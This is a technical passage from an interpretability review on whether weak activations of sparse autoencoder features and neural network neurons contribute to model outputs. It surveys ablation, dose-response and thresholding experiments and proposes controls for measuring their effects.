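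Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. When a different wrong answer replaced "Albany", the top features were sometimes broadly related to trivia questions or places. But a simpler prompt gave a similar result. After a quotation in which John says he wants to be alone, the model had to choose between "sad" and "happy". The features with the largest effects represented a need to be alone and sadness. The most active features, excluding those that fired on the start-of-sequence token, represented the need to be alone, but also the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and the word "alone".

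Both examples compare different features on one input, not weak and strong activations of the same feature. Different features have different gradients, so the feature with the larger activation can have the smaller effect, even when each feature's effect is proportional to its activation. For example, if feature A adds 0.1 to the logit difference per unit of activation and feature B adds 1, then A contributes 0.8 at an activation of 8, while B contributes 2 at an activation of 2. The California feature could also have been near its own maximum while ranking 97th on the prompt, because other features may have far larger activation ranges.

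When the researchers instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects on the answer "Boston", but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. A feature's effect can evidently depend on the question. The researchers don't report how strongly the California feature fired on each prompt, so part of the drop in its effect could come from a lower activation.

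*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) also compares features with one another by how often they fire, across 20 SAEs of four designs. In TopK SAEs, features that fired more often were more likely to be causally important (a rank correlation of 0.74). In the other three designs, the correlation was negative, between −0.10 and −0.70, so features that fired rarely were more likely to be important. The paper attributes the TopK exception to a link between how often a TopK feature fires and how large its activations are, which attribution scores reflect. A feature that fires rarely can fire strongly or weakly, so these correlations don't show how much weak activations contribute either.

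### Effects that change direction between contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, a July 2026 paper from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, argues more broadly that activation is a poor guide to behaviour. It examines whether removing the same feature in different contexts has the same effect on the output. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK, a TopK variant), each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12.

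For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. They ran the model once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without the feature, and recorded the difference as a vector of logit changes. They then scaled every vector to length one and checked whether the vectors for a feature pointed in the same direction. They excluded features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

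If a feature's effect were always f times one fixed vector, as in the one-layer model, all its scaled vectors would coincide. This almost never happened. The researchers linked features to facts about cities and countries, and of the 10,632 with enough contexts, 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Among 239 selections of features for tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, 3 had a single consistent direction, 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions and 74 had diffuse effects. The method could not assign a pattern to the other 159.

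This is expected of a feature that helps with copying, because removing it should lower "apple" in one context and "car" in another. It undermines any calculation that uses a single logit weight for a deep model. But it doesn't show that larger activations fail to have larger effects, because a feature's effect could double in size whenever its activation doubles and still point in a different direction each time.

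Scaling every effect to length one also discards effect size, which is needed to compare weak and strong firings. It gives a firing at 0.5 the same weight as a firing at 8, much as a count-weighted share does. If a feature's strong firings had consistent effects and its more numerous weak firings had erratic ones, the feature would count as inconsistent. The researchers recorded effect sizes separately and flagged features whose effect sizes varied a lot. Plotting those sizes against activation, and repeating the direction test on strong firings alone, would make their data directly relevant to the weak range.

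### Evidence from different doses

The direct way to test whether a feature's effect grows with its activation is to vary that activation. Bricken and colleagues did this informally for the Arabic feature. They showed ablation results for texts from two activation ranges. On the central token, the feature was about half as active in the lower range as in the higher one. It helped predict Arabic script in both ranges, and its effects were larger where it was more active.

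Their model is well suited to such a comparison because the SAE reads neurons after the only attention layer, so a firing can affect only the prediction at its own token. But they compared just two activation levels and gave no numbers for the result. The lower level was about half the higher one, far above a cut-off at a tenth of the maximum, and the texts were in Arabic at both levels. Most of the feature's weakest firings are on text that their test classifies as not Arabic, and the comparison didn't include those.

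Pinning experiments fix a feature at an extreme value. To confirm what the Arabic feature does, Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, set the feature to its maximum observed value and sampled continuations. Templeton and colleagues set a transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, which made Claude 3 Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise would not. They also set a feature for errors in code to a large negative value, which its encoder cannot produce, and the model predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the fault.

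Such results can't be scaled down to the weak range, because normalisation and saturation make the effect of a huge activation a poor guide to the effect of a tiny one. In gradient tests on four models, the two effects diverged at five times the maximum activation. The context also differs, because Templeton and colleagues point out that they intervened where the features were inactive, whereas features naturally fire weakly on text that partly excites them.

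### A dose-response test for the weak range

A proper test would measure one feature's downstream effect at many activation levels, most of them weak. It would need two sets of measurements, because the effect can depend on both the size of the activation and the context in which it occurs.

In the first set, the text stays fixed and only the activation varies. On a token where the feature fires at 8, for example, a researcher would set the activation to 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 and record the logits at each value, keeping the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the local formulas hold, a log-log plot of the change from the zero-activation run against the activation should have a slope of 1 for a logit and 2 for KL divergence. A curve that flattens at high activations would point to saturation, and one that stays near zero and then climbs steeply would point to a threshold.

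The first set shows what an activation of 0.5 does in contexts that normally produce 8. The second set covers contexts in which the feature naturally fires at 0.5. The researcher would draw natural firings at random from each activation level, ablate them one at a time, and record the change in loss and the KL divergence. If firings at 0.5 have the same average effect in both sets, size explains the difference between weak and strong firings. If the natural firings have a much smaller effect, the model is less sensitive to the feature in the contexts where it fires weakly.

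Almost any small change to x will alter the output a little, so each ablation of a weak firing needs a control that moves x by the same distance in a random direction. If the ablation's effect is no larger than the control's, it is not evidence that this particular feature matters at that level. Under the local formula, ablating a firing at a hundredth of the maximum produces a KL divergence ten thousand times smaller than ablating one at the maximum, so rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic could swamp it. Tokens with the very large vectors that Delisle and Tan studied should be analysed separately.

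The amount of computation shouldn't be a serious obstacle. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients needed to compute f·g for every firing in a text, whereas ablation takes a new forward pass for each firing. Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to decide which features to ablate. For a dose-response test, picking the ablated firings at random within each level would be safer. Picking by attribution would leave out firings that push a later neuron across a threshold, because the gradient can be close to zero just before the neuron switches on or off.

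To calculate the share of the effect that comes from weak activations, one multiplies the average effect at each level of the curve by the number of firings at that level, then divides the total below the cut-off by the total overall. This assumes that the effects of separate firings add up, which may not be true. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) makes the general point that a linear decoder does not guarantee additive effects, because later computation can make features reinforce or suppress one another.

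*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports a clear failure of this kind on a language prompt about Italy, where the researchers ablated two sets of ten features. The individual gradient predictions summed to a rise in the log-probability of the right answer of 0.18 for one set and 0.32 for the other, but the log-probability fell by 0.14 and 0.07 respectively. Weak firings of a single feature on neighbouring tokens might interact in a similar way, and only an experiment that removes them together would detect this.

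## Ablating a unit one activation range at a time

The most direct way to divide a unit's effect between weak and strong activations is to ablate the unit on one input at a time, record the change in loss, and add up the changes within each activation range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) did this for the neurons of an image classifier in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* and found that the inputs with the very highest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's total effect.

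### Every channel of an image classifier

The classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The neurons in this experiment are its channels, each of which applies one filter at every position in an image and outputs a map of activations. Oikarinen and Weng ablated every channel, one at a time, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by setting its activation to zero. They ranked the images for each channel by the average activation in its map.

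They defined a channel's impact on one image as

I = ½ [(C − C₀)/N + (L₀ − L)/S]

Here C is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and L is its loss on that image. C₀ and L₀ are the same quantities with the channel ablated. N is the number of images the intact network gets right, and S is its summed loss over all images, so both terms are fractions of the network's totals. A positive impact means the channel helped.

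Oikarinen and Weng then took the absolute value of I for each image and calculated what share of the total came from the images with the highest activations. The accuracy and loss changes therefore keep their signs when combined within an image, but a channel's benefit on one image can't offset its harm on another.

They report cumulative shares, averaged over channels. Subtracting these from one another gives the share of absolute impact in each separate range:

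| Images ranked by activation | First convolution | Last block | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.2% to 2% | 2.4% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| 2% to 10% | 9.7% | 25.8% | 21.2% |
| 10% to 50% | 42.8% | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| Bottom 50% | 44.8% | 15.5% | 22.5% |

CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method by the same researchers, uses the top 100 images, or 0.2%, to describe a neuron. Another method, MILAN, uses the top 15, which account for 0.26% of the impact.

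Oikarinen and Weng's conclusion that a neuron's impact is spread quite evenly across inputs is close to true in the first convolution but much less so in the last block. There, the rare images in the top 0.2% of activations each have ten times the average impact, while those in the bottom half have less than a third of the average.

These ranges are percentiles of images, while weak activations are usually defined as those below some fraction of the maximum. We can convert roughly between the two using one last-block neuron pictured in the paper. Its highest activation is 7.84, and the top 10% of images activate it at 1.13 or more, which is 14% of the maximum. If that neuron is typical, activations below about 14% of the maximum account for 61% of a last-block channel's absolute impact.

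Averaging the map probably makes this figure too high. A last-block map has 49 positions, so a channel with an activation of 14 at one position and zero elsewhere averages only 0.29. The image therefore ranks low, but the ablation also removes the strong activation, and the effect of removing it counts towards the low range. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, avoid this by dividing activations position by position. They cluster a vision neuron's nonzero activations and look for a combination of concepts that fits each cluster. In preliminary experiments, they observed that the network uses several activation ranges in its decisions.

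The accuracy term also makes the impact on a single image erratic. Suppose the network gets 40,000 of the 50,000 images right and has an average loss of 1. An image that goes from right to wrong then adds as much through the accuracy term as a change of 1.25 in its loss does through the loss term. Ablating a weak activation on a borderline image can therefore have a large impact, even if it hardly changes the probabilities.

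Some weak activations may reflect a second function of the neuron. Neuron 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng don't measure the effects of these two roles separately, but they test how much of a neuron's effect its description can reproduce. They replaced each last-block neuron's activations with values predicted from its description and measured the change in loss. A score of 0 is equivalent to always using the neuron's mean activation, and 1 is a perfect match. Descriptions of the highest activations scored at most 0.022, while their own descriptions, fitted to the whole range, scored up to 0.073.

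### Signed and absolute effects

Absolute impact measures how much a neuron's activations change the output, whether for better or worse. The low range could therefore account for 61% of it and still contribute nothing to the network's average performance. Oikarinen and Weng don't report signed totals by range, so their results can't rule this out.

The hypothetical SAE feature with 900 firings at 0.5, 90 at 3 and 10 at 8 shows how this could happen. Suppose that ablating half of the weak firings raises the loss by about 0.05 each, and ablating the other half lowers it by the same amount. The numbers below are invented and summed over the firings in each row:

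| Activation | Firings | Loss increases | Loss decreases | Net change | Absolute change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| 3 | 90 | 24 | 15 | 9 | 39 | 9 |
| 8 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 53 | 39 | 14 | 92 | 15 |

Weak firings account for 0% of the net change, 48% of the absolute change and 7% of the KL divergence. If the effects of separate ablations are additive, removing all the weak firings would leave the average loss unchanged but change the prediction at 900 tokens.

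Even a direction unrelated to the text would produce small changes that add up over many weak firings, so it is easy to read too much into an absolute total. The random-direction control is therefore especially important for absolute changes.

This affects KL divergence less because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small activation. Let p be the model's original probabilities and q its probabilities after the ablation. If token v comes next, the loss changes by log p_v − log q_v, and KL divergence is the average of this quantity over tokens drawn from p. If the text followed p exactly, the average signed change would therefore equal the average KL divergence. In the invented weak range, the KL total is 1 and the net change is 0, so those firings help slightly less on real text than they would if the text followed p.

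### Why neurons are a poor guide to SAE features

SAE features differ from neurons in ways that should mostly lower the share of the effect that comes from weak activations. The most obvious difference is density. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) found that the values of a neuron in the language model Llama-3.2-3B follow a roughly bell-shaped curve for texts of one class. Such a neuron is almost never exactly zero, so ablating it changes something on nearly every input. Ablating an SAE feature does nothing on most tokens, because the feature is already zero there, so small effects have far fewer inputs on which to accumulate.

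The percentiles also aren't comparable between units with different densities. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, all of its direct effect comes from the top 1% of tokens by definition. A useful comparison has to rank only the tokens on which the feature fires.

Setting a dense neuron to zero can itself be disruptive. If a neuron's average activation is 2 and later layers have adapted to that level, ablating an activation of 1 moves the neuron further from its average, and part of the measured effect comes from this unusual state. SAE features are normally zero, so this problem should be much smaller for them. Correcting for it should lower the weak share too.

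Neurons also mix concepts. If an SAE gave neuron 136's dog-like animals their own feature, their effect would no longer count towards the weak range of the snow feature. This would lower the weak share, but separating out a concept responsible for the strong activations would raise it.

SAEs separate concepts only partly. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of several parts of speech and measured how much these sets overlapped. The overlap was about 38% for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and about 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features. Training with an L1 penalty can also preserve weak activations. The neuron results therefore suggest that weak activations account for a smaller share of the downstream effect in SAE features, but they don't show how much smaller.

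*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to measuring the effect of weak activations. It suppressed eight features of an SAE trained on an image classifier. Suppressing a feature only at the location where it was most active had almost no effect on the output. Suppressing it everywhere lowered the score of the correct class by an average of 0.098, while a random control stayed near zero. Most of the effect therefore came from outside the strongest location. But the other locations may have included activations nearly as strong, so the experiment doesn't isolate weak activations.

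### The same measurement for one SAE feature

To apply the method to an SAE feature, one would first collect every token on which the feature fires in a random sample of ordinary text, which keeps weak and strong firings in their real proportions. If strong firings are too rare, one can oversample them and then weight each range by its true frequency. The ranges should be fixed before the ablations, and the lowest one should start just above zero.

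Each ablation subtracts the feature's contribution fd from x and leaves the SAE's residual error in place. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses the same edit to compare matched features in different SAEs, partly because ablation has no strength to tune. It discards effects below a minimum size so that its error measure never divides by a number close to zero. A study of weak activations shouldn't do this, because the only weak firings left would be those with unusually large effects. It should instead count every firing and divide only once, after adding up the effects in each range.

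The ablation should cover one token at a time, because otherwise a strong activation earlier in the text could contribute to the change measured at a weak one. Attention can carry the effect to later tokens, so the loss change should include the predictions at the ablated token and every later token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also ablated features one by one at a single token and compared the logits at every affected token. It found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the output, with an effective size of 10% to 14% of all the logit differences, compared with 60% for individual residual stream channels. This difference is another reason not to treat neurons and features as interchangeable.

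For each range, the results should include the number of firings and the totals for signed loss change, absolute loss change and KL divergence. The average gradient in each range would help show whether a small effect comes from small activations or from lower sensitivity.

Narrow ranges make such averages easier to interpret, because they limit the covariance between activation and gradient. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* shows that, for an ablation at one position, the size of this covariance relative to the product of the two averages is

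|corr(f, g)| × CV(f) × CV(g)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, has a CV of about 10 across all tokens. Activations spread evenly between 1 and 2 have a CV of 0.19. The covariance is therefore usually minor within a narrow range, unless the average gradient is close to zero.

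Every total should have a confidence interval, especially the signed one. In the invented table, the standard deviation of the weak loss changes is about 0.05, so the net total for 900 firings has a standard error of 0.05 × √900 = 1.5 and a 95% interval from about −3 to 3. Even if the overall net change of 14 were known exactly, the weak share could be between −21% and 21%. Narrowing this to about ±2% would take 100 times as many firings, or 100,000 ablations for one feature. Far fewer should be enough for KL divergence, because positive and negative changes don't cancel. Firings from the same document may have similar effects, so the intervals should come from resampling whole documents instead of individual tokens.

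Even at a single token, the effects of separate ablations can fail to add up to the effect of a combined one. Delisle and Tan took the 50 features with the largest ablation effects in each of several models and split each feature's contribution into a part along the dominant direction of x and a part perpendicular to it. In Pythia-1.4B, removing the whole contributions one feature at a time raised the loss by a total of 2.68 nats per prediction, but the totals for the two parts summed to 2.91. In Pythia-160M, the part along the dominant direction had an effect of −0.03. The total from single-token ablations therefore needs checking against an experiment that removes a whole range at once.

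### Interventions limited to a range

Haider and colleagues developed a way to ablate a neuron only within a chosen activation range. For each class of text, such as business news, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's activations. They set the neuron to zero only when its activation fell between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ, and compared this with always setting it to zero.

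In Llama-3.2-3B, both interventions were applied to 30% of the neurons in the penultimate layer. On a four-class news dataset, both lowered accuracy on the targeted class by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 66 points with whole-neuron zeroing and by 48 with the range-limited version. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text rose from 7.01 to 12.76 with whole-neuron zeroing and to 8.02 with the range-limited version, which correspond to loss increases of 0.60 and 0.14 nats. Values outside the range evidently mattered a great deal for ordinary text, though zeroing them added almost nothing to the damage on the targeted class.

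Fereidouni and colleagues ran the same comparison on features from four SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and one for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With a Gemma SAE of about 65,000 features and an L0 of 93, zeroing selected features entirely raised perplexity on the news dataset by 4.76, while zeroing them only within the typical range raised it by 0.54. Accuracy on the targeted class fell by 67 points either way. Across five datasets, the perplexity increase from range-limited zeroing was 8% to 43% of the increase from full zeroing for this SAE, and 27% to 66% for the DeepSeek SAE.

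For many features, the range-limited intervention probably removes the weak firings along with the typical ones, so the remainder should not be treated as the effect of weak firing. An SAE activation can't be negative, and the range's lower limit, μ − 2.5σ, is above zero only if σ is less than 0.4μ. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the targeted class has a range from −0.5 to 4.5, which covers every weak firing. Zeroing that feature entirely would remove only the additional activations above 4.5. If the averages include texts on which the feature is off, the lower limit falls below zero even more easily. A feature that always fires at the same strength would have to fire on more than 86% of the texts in a class to keep the limit positive, and the researchers included features that fire on as few as 10%.

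Fereidouni and colleagues also tested a method that estimates the probability that the targeted class produced the observed activation, then reduces the activation by that fraction. If the probability is 0.25, for example, an activation of 0.8 becomes 0.6. In the same Gemma SAE, this raised perplexity on the news dataset by only 0.23. The result isn't directly comparable with that of range-limited zeroing, because the new method can alter nearly all features that fire often enough, whereas range-limited zeroing alters only the most active 20% to 30%.

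All of these edits are made just before the model's output layer, so no later attention or neuron layers can respond to them. The results therefore provide little evidence about a feature in the middle of a model, where thresholds and interactions might make weak activations matter more or less. The researchers also changed many features together, so the effects can't be attributed to any single one.

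To measure the effect of weak firings, a researcher would only have to change the limits of the range. Using the activations recorded in the unedited run, they could remove one feature's weak firings, its strong firings, and all of its firings in separate runs, leaving other features alone. Let E_weak, E_strong and E_all be the resulting changes in average loss. The difference E_all − (E_weak + E_strong) is the interaction between the two ranges. For example, if E_weak is 0.001, E_strong is 0.009 and E_all is 0.014, the interaction is 0.004, which is larger than E_weak. The weak firings' share of the total would be 7% if the interaction is counted with the strong firings, and 36% if it is counted with the weak ones.

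## Removing all weak activations from a trained dictionary

The effects of separate ablations may not add up to their combined effect, so researchers also need experiments that remove many weak activations together. The broadest version is post-hoc thresholding, which sets every activation below a cut-off to zero in an SAE that is already trained. Testing a whole dictionary this way takes only one pass over the text for each cut-off. The result is an average over all features, so it doesn't show which features' effects depend on their weak activations. The few published results suggest that language models use some of the information in weak activations, but the experiments lack the controls needed to measure how much.

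### The procedure

1. Run the model on a sample of text and record every feature's activation on every token. If the decoder directions differ in length, multiply each activation by the length of its direction.
2. Choose a cut-off, either one value for the whole dictionary or a separate value for each feature.
3. Set every activation below the cut-off to zero and leave the others unchanged.
4. Decode the remaining activations, put the result back into the model at the SAE's layer and run the later layers.
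5. Record L0, the reconstruction error, the loss and the KL divergence from the run without a cut-off.
6. Repeat with higher cut-offs and plot each outcome as the cut-off rises.

Lowering the encoder's offset, which may look like an easier way to do step 3, also weakens the strong activations. A reader pointed this out in a comment on *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a forum post that tests thresholding on a small language model. A cut-off of 0.1 leaves an activation of 0.2 unchanged, while lowering the offset by 0.1 reduces it and every stronger activation by 0.1.

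According to the same post, if weak activations only help the SAE copy noise in the model's vector, removing them should raise the reconstruction error and leave the loss unchanged. If the loss rises too, the model was using some of what they carried. A flat loss curve doesn't rule out such use, because helpful and harmful changes can cancel in the average, so step 5 includes the KL divergence.

### One cut-off or many

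The forum post compares four rules for which activations to remove: the lowest k on each token, those below a fixed percentage of the feature's maximum (such as 10%), those below a percentile of the feature's activations, and those below a single threshold for the whole dictionary (such as 0.1). The single threshold gave the best trade-off between L0 and loss.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) recommends against using the same absolute threshold for every feature. The paper recorded each feature's maximum activation over 17.5 million tokens and found that the maxima varied widely, so one feature might never reach a value that another exceeds nearly every time it fires. It therefore divided each activation by the feature's maximum before applying a threshold.

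A global threshold works well for making a dictionary sparser, but poorly for measuring how much of a feature's effect comes from its weak activations. If removing an activation f raises the squared error by f², or by f² + λf for an SAE with an L1 penalty, the increase depends only on the activation's size. Removing the smallest activations in the whole dictionary, as a global threshold does, therefore adds the least error for a given number of removals. But features differ in scale, so a threshold of 0.5 would delete a feature with a maximum of 0.4 altogether, while removing only activations below 1.25% of the maximum from a feature that reaches 40.

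*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues for a minimum activation from how the encoder works. An activation comes from the dot product of x with the feature's encoder vector, so a small activation usually means that x points only slightly in that direction. The feature has probably not detected its signal, so the paper advises ignoring such activations when evaluating features. This is a reasonable argument about what the encoder has detected, but the decoder adds fd to the reconstruction whether or not the detection was correct. We therefore have to measure the output to find out whether weak activations matter.

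### Keeping or dropping the residual

Let r be the sum of the vectors fd that the weak activations contribute on one token. A researcher can keep the residual x − x̂ by giving the later layers x − r and comparing the outcome with that of the ordinary model, or drop it by giving them x̂ − r and comparing the outcome with that of the full reconstruction x̂.

If we mix the two designs, we count the SAE's own error as an effect of removing the weak firings. Suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 3.00, the full reconstruction has 3.21 and the thresholded reconstruction has 3.25. Removing the weak firings raises the loss by 0.04. Comparing the thresholded reconstruction with the ordinary model would give 0.25, but 0.21 of that is the SAE's own error.

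Even a consistent experiment can give different answers in the two designs. With the residual kept, the edit moves the model's vector by r, a squared distance of ‖r‖². With the residual dropped, the squared error rises by

‖e + r‖² − ‖e‖² = ‖r‖² + 2(e·r)

For the optimal code of an SAE with an L1 penalty, e·d equals λ/2 for every active feature, so the last term equals λ times the summed weak activation. If 250 weak activations of 0.5 have perpendicular directions and λ is 1, then ‖r‖² is 62.5 and the last term is 125. Dropping the residual therefore makes the weak activations' effect on squared error appear three times as large.

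The extra term exists because the L1 penalty shrinks every activation in the SAE. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) cites a derivation by Wright and Sharkey in which the SAE learns a true activation g as g minus a constant, here λ/2. With λ = 1, a true activation of 1 becomes 0.5 and a true activation of 8.5 becomes 8. The missing 0.5 stays in the residual, so ablation that keeps the residual removes only half of the weak signal but 94% of the strong one. The comparison therefore understates the effect of weak activations relative to strong ones.

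Keeping the residual is still the better choice for studying the model's own computation. Dropping it shows how well a sparser dictionary would substitute for the model's vector. Because shrinkage affects both results, reporting both designs is safest for an L1 SAE.

### Matched removals

Removing any 250 activations would probably raise the loss somewhat, so a rise after thresholding is hard to interpret without a control. The simplest control removes the same number of activations on each token, chosen at random from all active features. A stricter control removes strong activations that add up to the same total as the weak ones.

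Consider a token with 250 features at 0.5 and 50 at 3. A cut-off of 1 would reduce the number of active features from 300 to 50. The controls would compare as follows:

| What is removed | Firings | Summed activation | Summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weak firings | 250 | 125 | 63 |
| Random firings, same number | 250 | 229 | 427 |
| Strong firings, same summed activation | 42 | 126 | 378 |
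| Strong firings, same summed squares | 7 | 21 | 63 |

The random control includes about 42 strong firings on average, so it should do more damage than thresholding even if weak activations are as useful as their size suggests. If it does less damage, something unusual is happening in the weak range. Otherwise, the comparison shows only that small activations matter less than typical ones, which few people dispute.

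The control matched on summed activation tests whether a unit of weak activation has as much effect as a unit of strong activation. If the later layers respond linearly and are equally sensitive to both groups, the two removals should change a logit by similar amounts. They would still differ in KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. The last row therefore tests whether removing weak firings does as much damage per unit of squared error as removing strong ones. This comparison also helps in judging a claim that thresholding raises error and loss "similarly", since the two have different units.

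A few unusual features can distort the strong-firing controls, especially features along the dominant direction of x, whose ablation effects are inflated. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose squared cosine with that direction was at least 0.01, which was only 0.72% to 3.92% of the features that ever fired. In GPT-2, the average loss increase from ablating one of the 50 most important features then fell from 0.0966 to 0.0130. If the strong group contains such features, the weak group may look harmless by comparison. A researcher can exempt them from removal in both groups, which leaves the dictionary and its full reconstruction unchanged.

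### Lost length and lost information

Removing activations usually makes the reconstructed vector shorter. Part of the rise in loss may come from this shortening, even if the surviving features carry all the information the model needs. To check this, a researcher can multiply what remains of the reconstruction by a constant that restores the length of the full reconstruction. If the feature directions in the example are perpendicular, the squared length falls from 512.5 to 450, so the constant is about 1.07.

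A better version adjusts each surviving activation separately. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a suitable procedure, though it was used there to study shrinkage. The procedure keeps the set of active features fixed and searches for the non-negative activations that give the lowest squared error with the existing decoder. In ReLU SAEs, the new activations were larger on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had made them too small. The refitted activations improved both reconstruction and next-token loss in ReLU and TopK SAEs.

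Refitting therefore helps even when nothing has been removed. A controlled comparison requires refitting both the full set of active features and the thresholded set. If only the thresholded set were refit, correcting the shrinkage would offset some of the damage from thresholding and make the weak activations look less important than they are.

If refitting the 50 remaining features recovers most of the lost accuracy, their directions could already represent most of what the weak activations contributed. Chance should explain very little of such a recovery, because 50 directions can reproduce on average only about 2% of the squared length of a random vector with 2,304 entries, the size used by Gemma-2-2B.

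The decoder should stay fixed during the refit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* fine-tunes the decoder and a scaling factor for each feature after pruning its SAEs, and notes that this may repair flaws the pruning introduced. Fine-tuning the decoder is useful for building a good small dictionary, but in an experiment on weak activations, the decoder could learn new directions that replace the information under test.

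Much of the increase in loss from an ablation can come from shrinking a signal. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied small language models trained with nearly all their weights at zero. In one model, an attention layer seemed to amplify a signal written by the layer before it. Setting the attention layer's contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token. Replacing it with a linear function of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, an increase more than 80% smaller. But they warn that rescaling is a powerful intervention that can hide cases where one component carries several concepts. A refit that lowers the loss is more convincing if it also works on text not used to choose the method.

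### Why joint removal can cost more

Single ablations can greatly underestimate the damage from thresholding. Removing one weak firing while keeping the residual moves the model's vector by a squared distance of f². For the whole group, the squared distance is

‖r‖² = Σ fᵢ² + Σ fᵢ fⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)

where the second sum covers every ordered pair of different weak features. The first sum is what one would get by adding up single removals. The second is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a dictionary with more features than x has entries can't have only perpendicular directions.

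If n features all have activation f and their directions have an average cosine of c, the formula becomes

‖r‖² = n f² [1 + (n − 1)c]

The number of pairs grows with the square of n, so even a tiny average cosine can matter when many features are active. The token with 250 features at 0.5 and 50 at 3 shows the difference:

| Group | Squared length, perpendicular directions | Squared length, average cosine 0.02 |
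|---|---|---|
| 250 firings at 0.5 | 62.5 | 374 |
| 50 firings at 3 | 450 | 891 |
| Weak group's share | 12% | 30% |

The alignment multiplies the weak group's squared length by six but only doubles that of the strong group, which has fewer features. The shares leave out any overlap between the two groups, which would add a term that belongs to neither.

The higher weak share requires the weak vectors to tilt slightly but consistently towards a common direction, with an average cosine of 0.02. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about that magnitude, but half are negative, so they average almost zero and leave the weak share near 12%. If the average were slightly negative, removing the weak activations together would have less effect than the single removals suggest. At an average of −1/249, or about −0.004, the 250 weak vectors would cancel completely. The dominant-direction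 features in TopK SAEs show this kind of cancellation.

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) found evidence that weaker activations tend to overlap more. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, they ranked the active features on each token by activation and compared their decoder directions. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the cosine similarity rose towards the weaker end of the ranking. The ranking is within a token, so a feature near the bottom could still be close to its own maximum. They also didn't compare joint removal with single removals, so the size of the interaction remains unknown. It would be easy to measure in any SAE by dividing ‖r‖² by the sum of the squared activations on each token.

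Effects on the output can add up in a similar way. Suppose removing any one of 250 weak activations shifts the logits by the same small amount in the same direction. Removing all of them shifts the logits 250 times as far. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, it becomes about 62,500 times that of a single removal, while the sum over single removals is only 250 times. If the shifts are unrelated, the joint KL divergence should be close to the sum. Both estimates hold only while the changes are small.

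### What thresholding experiments have found

Templeton and colleagues report informally that rounding small activations to zero can improve specificity at the low end of a feature's range "without substantially increasing the reconstruction error of the SAE". They mention this to explain why they aren't very concerned about the poor specificity of very weak activations, which they don't expect to be especially meaningful.

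The passage gives no cut-off and no figures for specificity, error or loss. Specificity improves somewhat almost automatically, because the cut removes the firings that fit the description worst. The error could also rise noticeably without seeming substantial. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and an increase from 35% to 37% would raise the error by only about 6%. Squaring the activations gives weak firings the least weight, so a small change in reconstruction error could also accompany a larger effect on the output. The remark is useful because it comes from people who had the data, but it is weak evidence about downstream effects.

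*Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* provides a loss figure. The experiment used Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and an L1 SAE trained on its residual stream at layer 3. One SAE feature fires mostly on apostrophes, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting the "s" that often follows. At lower activations the feature fires on similar text, and at still lower ones it fires on a huge number of unrelated tokens. The researchers wanted to know whether these weak activations matter to the model or only reflect noise.

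A global threshold that halved L0 raised the next-token loss by about 0.08 nats, which corresponds to an 8% rise in perplexity. Because it removes half of all firings, this threshold must lie at the median activation, which was 0.28 in a few examples from the post. Reconstruction error also rose. The researchers had said that a higher error with an unchanged loss would support the noise hypothesis, but they concluded that low activations were similarly important for both reconstruction and loss. SAEs with other L0 values showed the same general pattern.

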